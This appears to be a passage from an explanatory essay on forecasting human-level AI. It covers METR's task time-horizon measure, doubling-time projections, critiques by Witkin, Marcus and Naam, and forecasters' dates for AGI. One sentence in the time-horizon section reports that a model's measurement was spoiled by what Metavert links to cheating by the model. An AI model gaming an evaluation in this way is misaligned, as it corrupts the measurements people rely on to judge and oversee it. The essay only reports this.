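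Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's cautions. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

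The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's report alarming but grants that results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This matters for long forecasts because spending can't keep multiplying for decades. Governments or developers could also deliberately slow the trend, as Anthropic's chief executive has asked the industry to do.

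It seems safe to expect scores to keep rising for the next year or two. Past scores are a poor guide to the next ten years or more, because researchers have tested general-purpose models on exams only since about 2020.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

Exams sample professional work badly, as the much lower scores on real projects show. METR's time horizon is an attempt to fix this by testing models on tasks instead of exam questions and measuring difficulty in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

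1. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean) to get the task's length.
2. A model with access to tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

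The curve is logistic, the same shape that joins benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish much faster than people. The odds vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance would get more out of the model than "50%" suggests.

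Hours have two advantages over exam marks: employers already measure work in them, and the scale has no maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the first five values in this table:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
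| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." For Mythos Preview, the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this set of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this is because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert links to cheating by the model.

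Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended.

### From 12 hours to a working month

A full-time worker puts in about 167 hours a month. To get there from 12 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 times.

How long this takes depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A common round figure is four months.

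The starting point also depends on how often the model has to succeed. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model's success curve crosses 80%, is much shorter. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and Mythos Preview raised it to 3 hours 6 minutes in May.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
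| 12 hours at 50% (February 2026) | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 hours at 80% (April 2026) | 6.8 | 20 months | 27 months | 48 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (May 2026) | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

Models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate between January 2027 and May 2028, and with an 80% success rate between late 2027 and spring 2030. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every four months, requiring the higher success rate delays the forecast by about a year.

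Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. If Mythos Preview's time horizon is 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, the formula gives a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and about four minutes at 99%. These are rough guesses. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because a few broken tasks could change it a lot, and measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

The starting value is also a large source of error. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, a horizon of one working month was 1.3 doublings away in February 2026, or about five months at one doubling every four months, but if the true horizon was 5 hours, it was 20 months away.

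The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, which may partly explain the fast doubling times measured since 2023 or 2024. This is a reason to prefer the slower columns of the table, though the horizon also grew quickly after o1.

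It isn't clear what would count as a 167-hour task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. A month of programming usually consists of dozens of smaller jobs. Cotra expected horizons above 100 hours by the end of 2026, but AI Productivity quotes her as saying that at that length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down".

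### Are timed tasks enough like work?

METR's tasks resemble real work more than exams do, but METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would be faster. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields. Each task has a clear goal that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

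Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems are fatal. He points out that models on these tasks don't have to coordinate with anyone, rarely have to use a limited resource efficiently and seldom face consequences for a mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in his 2025 critique *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects rating a model by how long people take on tasks it gets right half the time.

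Witkin's objection to the sample is weaker when applied to the rate of growth. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection that the tasks lack features of real work is harder to answer, because models may improve more slowly at handling those features.

The best defence of the time horizon is that a forecast may not need to cover all work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to automate AI research first and then to improve quickly at everything else. On this view, software tasks are the right ones to measure. The evidence from Anthropic partly supports this idea, although the company's staff were still mainly using AI as an assistant.

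But not all AI research involves software with automatic tests. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench, METR's own research benchmark, have quick feedback and few things going on at once, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

### Will everything else keep pace?

The argument that other abilities will keep pace starts with results from other tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

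If two abilities improve at the same rate, the weaker one lags by a fixed time, even if the gap between them is large. An ability with a horizon 30 times shorter needs about five extra doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the weaker ability improves more slowly, the delay grows, and the forecast can be wrong by many years.

Slower improvement is plausible because the reinforcement learning behind the recent gains works best when a program can check the answer. METR's November update tested some abilities where that is difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe the level models had reached in late 2026, but METR would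 have to repeat the tests on later models to measure the rate of improvement.

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies already show a slower rate. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at their own researchers' tasks, grouped by length. Naam estimates that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

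Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work could then account for a factor of only three or four. The slow growth is a bigger problem for forecasts that human-level work will arrive soon, but it was measured over four months at one company. Researchers may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

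Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. Models would reach 80% success on a month of real research work in late 2029 if each doubling takes four months, and in early 2032 if each takes seven.

### What the forecasters are predicting

Published dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
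|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including SAT mathematics | August 2028 |
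| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including MMLU | October 2032 |
| AI Digest survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |

The AI Digest survey sets the strictest condition, because it requires machines to do every task, apparently including physical ones. The expert panel's definition is also demanding. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay the date. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

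The question also asks when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The institute had previously corrected its report on another question after readers pointed out that it had blurred this distinction between events and opinions.

The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the experts give a 75% chance of agreement by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% chance by 2050 and the 75% chance by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

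The same panel also forecast METR's measure, which provides rare evidence of how much weight experts place on tests. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. It was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, so it would need 2.4 doublings, and even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months it would get there in autumn 2027. Experts apparently expected the trend to slow. They also expected AGI about 20 years after that milestone, so they must think that long software tasks cover only a small part of what their definition of AGI requires.

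The experts' short-term forecast already looks too low. The median expert predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project relies on tests much more. Its model uses METR's horizon to estimate how much computing power an automated programmer would need. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in the first update of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for that programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November Kokotajlo was writing that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, seemed likely in 2027 after all. Most people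 who worry about such an explosion still thought it was a few years away. The dates for an automated programmer concern only one occupation, so they don't directly contradict the 2050 forecast.

Only the Metaculus questions, whose dates here are from July 2026, explicitly include exam scores. To count as "weakly general AI", a system must reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, hold a convincing conversation, solve language puzzles and learn an old Atari game. GPT-4 scored above that percentile in 2023, but the question also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on the web has almost certainly exceeded that limit.

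The harder question requires a system to average 90% on MMLU, which o1 did in 2024, and to score at least 75% in every subject. So many of MMLU's virology questions are faulty that a good solver might not reach 75% in that subject. The same system must also assemble a model car, and exam scores are little help in forecasting whether it can.

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is not the latest edition, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Doing every task seems to include doing every occupation, so beliefs about test scores can't explain the 69-year difference.

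The AI Digest survey, whose respondents tended to expect rapid progress, gives the most direct evidence on whether test scores can settle these disagreements. Respondents who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so their accuracy didn't show which group was right about human-level AI. The disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades, is largely about whether benchmarks are a good proxy for the rest of cognitive work.

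### The sceptics and their record

Many sceptics accept that scores will rise but argue that other kinds of obstacles remain. One is reliability over long periods. Margondai and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business in which every model tested had some runs that went wrong and never recovered. Running out of space in the context window didn't explain the failures. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks. Both results are from 2024 and 2025 models, so these performance levels are out of date.

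A more lasting objection is that models struggle to learn on the job. An employee can remember a correction, whereas training a deployed model further on new material can damage what it already knows. People also need far less practice. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times as many. METR's tasks can't measure the weakness in learning on the job, because they compare models with people who are also new to the project. Saved notes help, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, but nobody has established that they can replace years of experience.

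Cost and slow adoption are weaker objections to these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition already limits cost, and it requires only that a system be on sale, not that it be widely used. Adoption matters more for forecasts of jobs or growth. In late 2025, 21% of US workers said that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose faster, growing about 4.8 times during 2025.

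Believers in short timelines reply that models have passed limits that sceptics named before. When GAIA, a set of questions designed to be simple for people, came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later systems have scored much higher. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from almost zero within months. In 2025 Marcus ridiculed a prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take longer than an hour. He was probably right about the messiest tasks, but by the end of that year models were producing usable work on most of the MIT study's text-based tasks, which took people about an hour and a half.

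This record is a good reason to doubt claims that models will never pass a particular test, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that no one has managed to test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark and were still useless for most tasks. Both sides of the forecasting debate could learn more from repeated measurements of work that is hard to check. For example, if METR's staff started choosing to use evaluations that models designed, that would be better evidence that human-level cognitive work will arrive soon than another perfect exam score.
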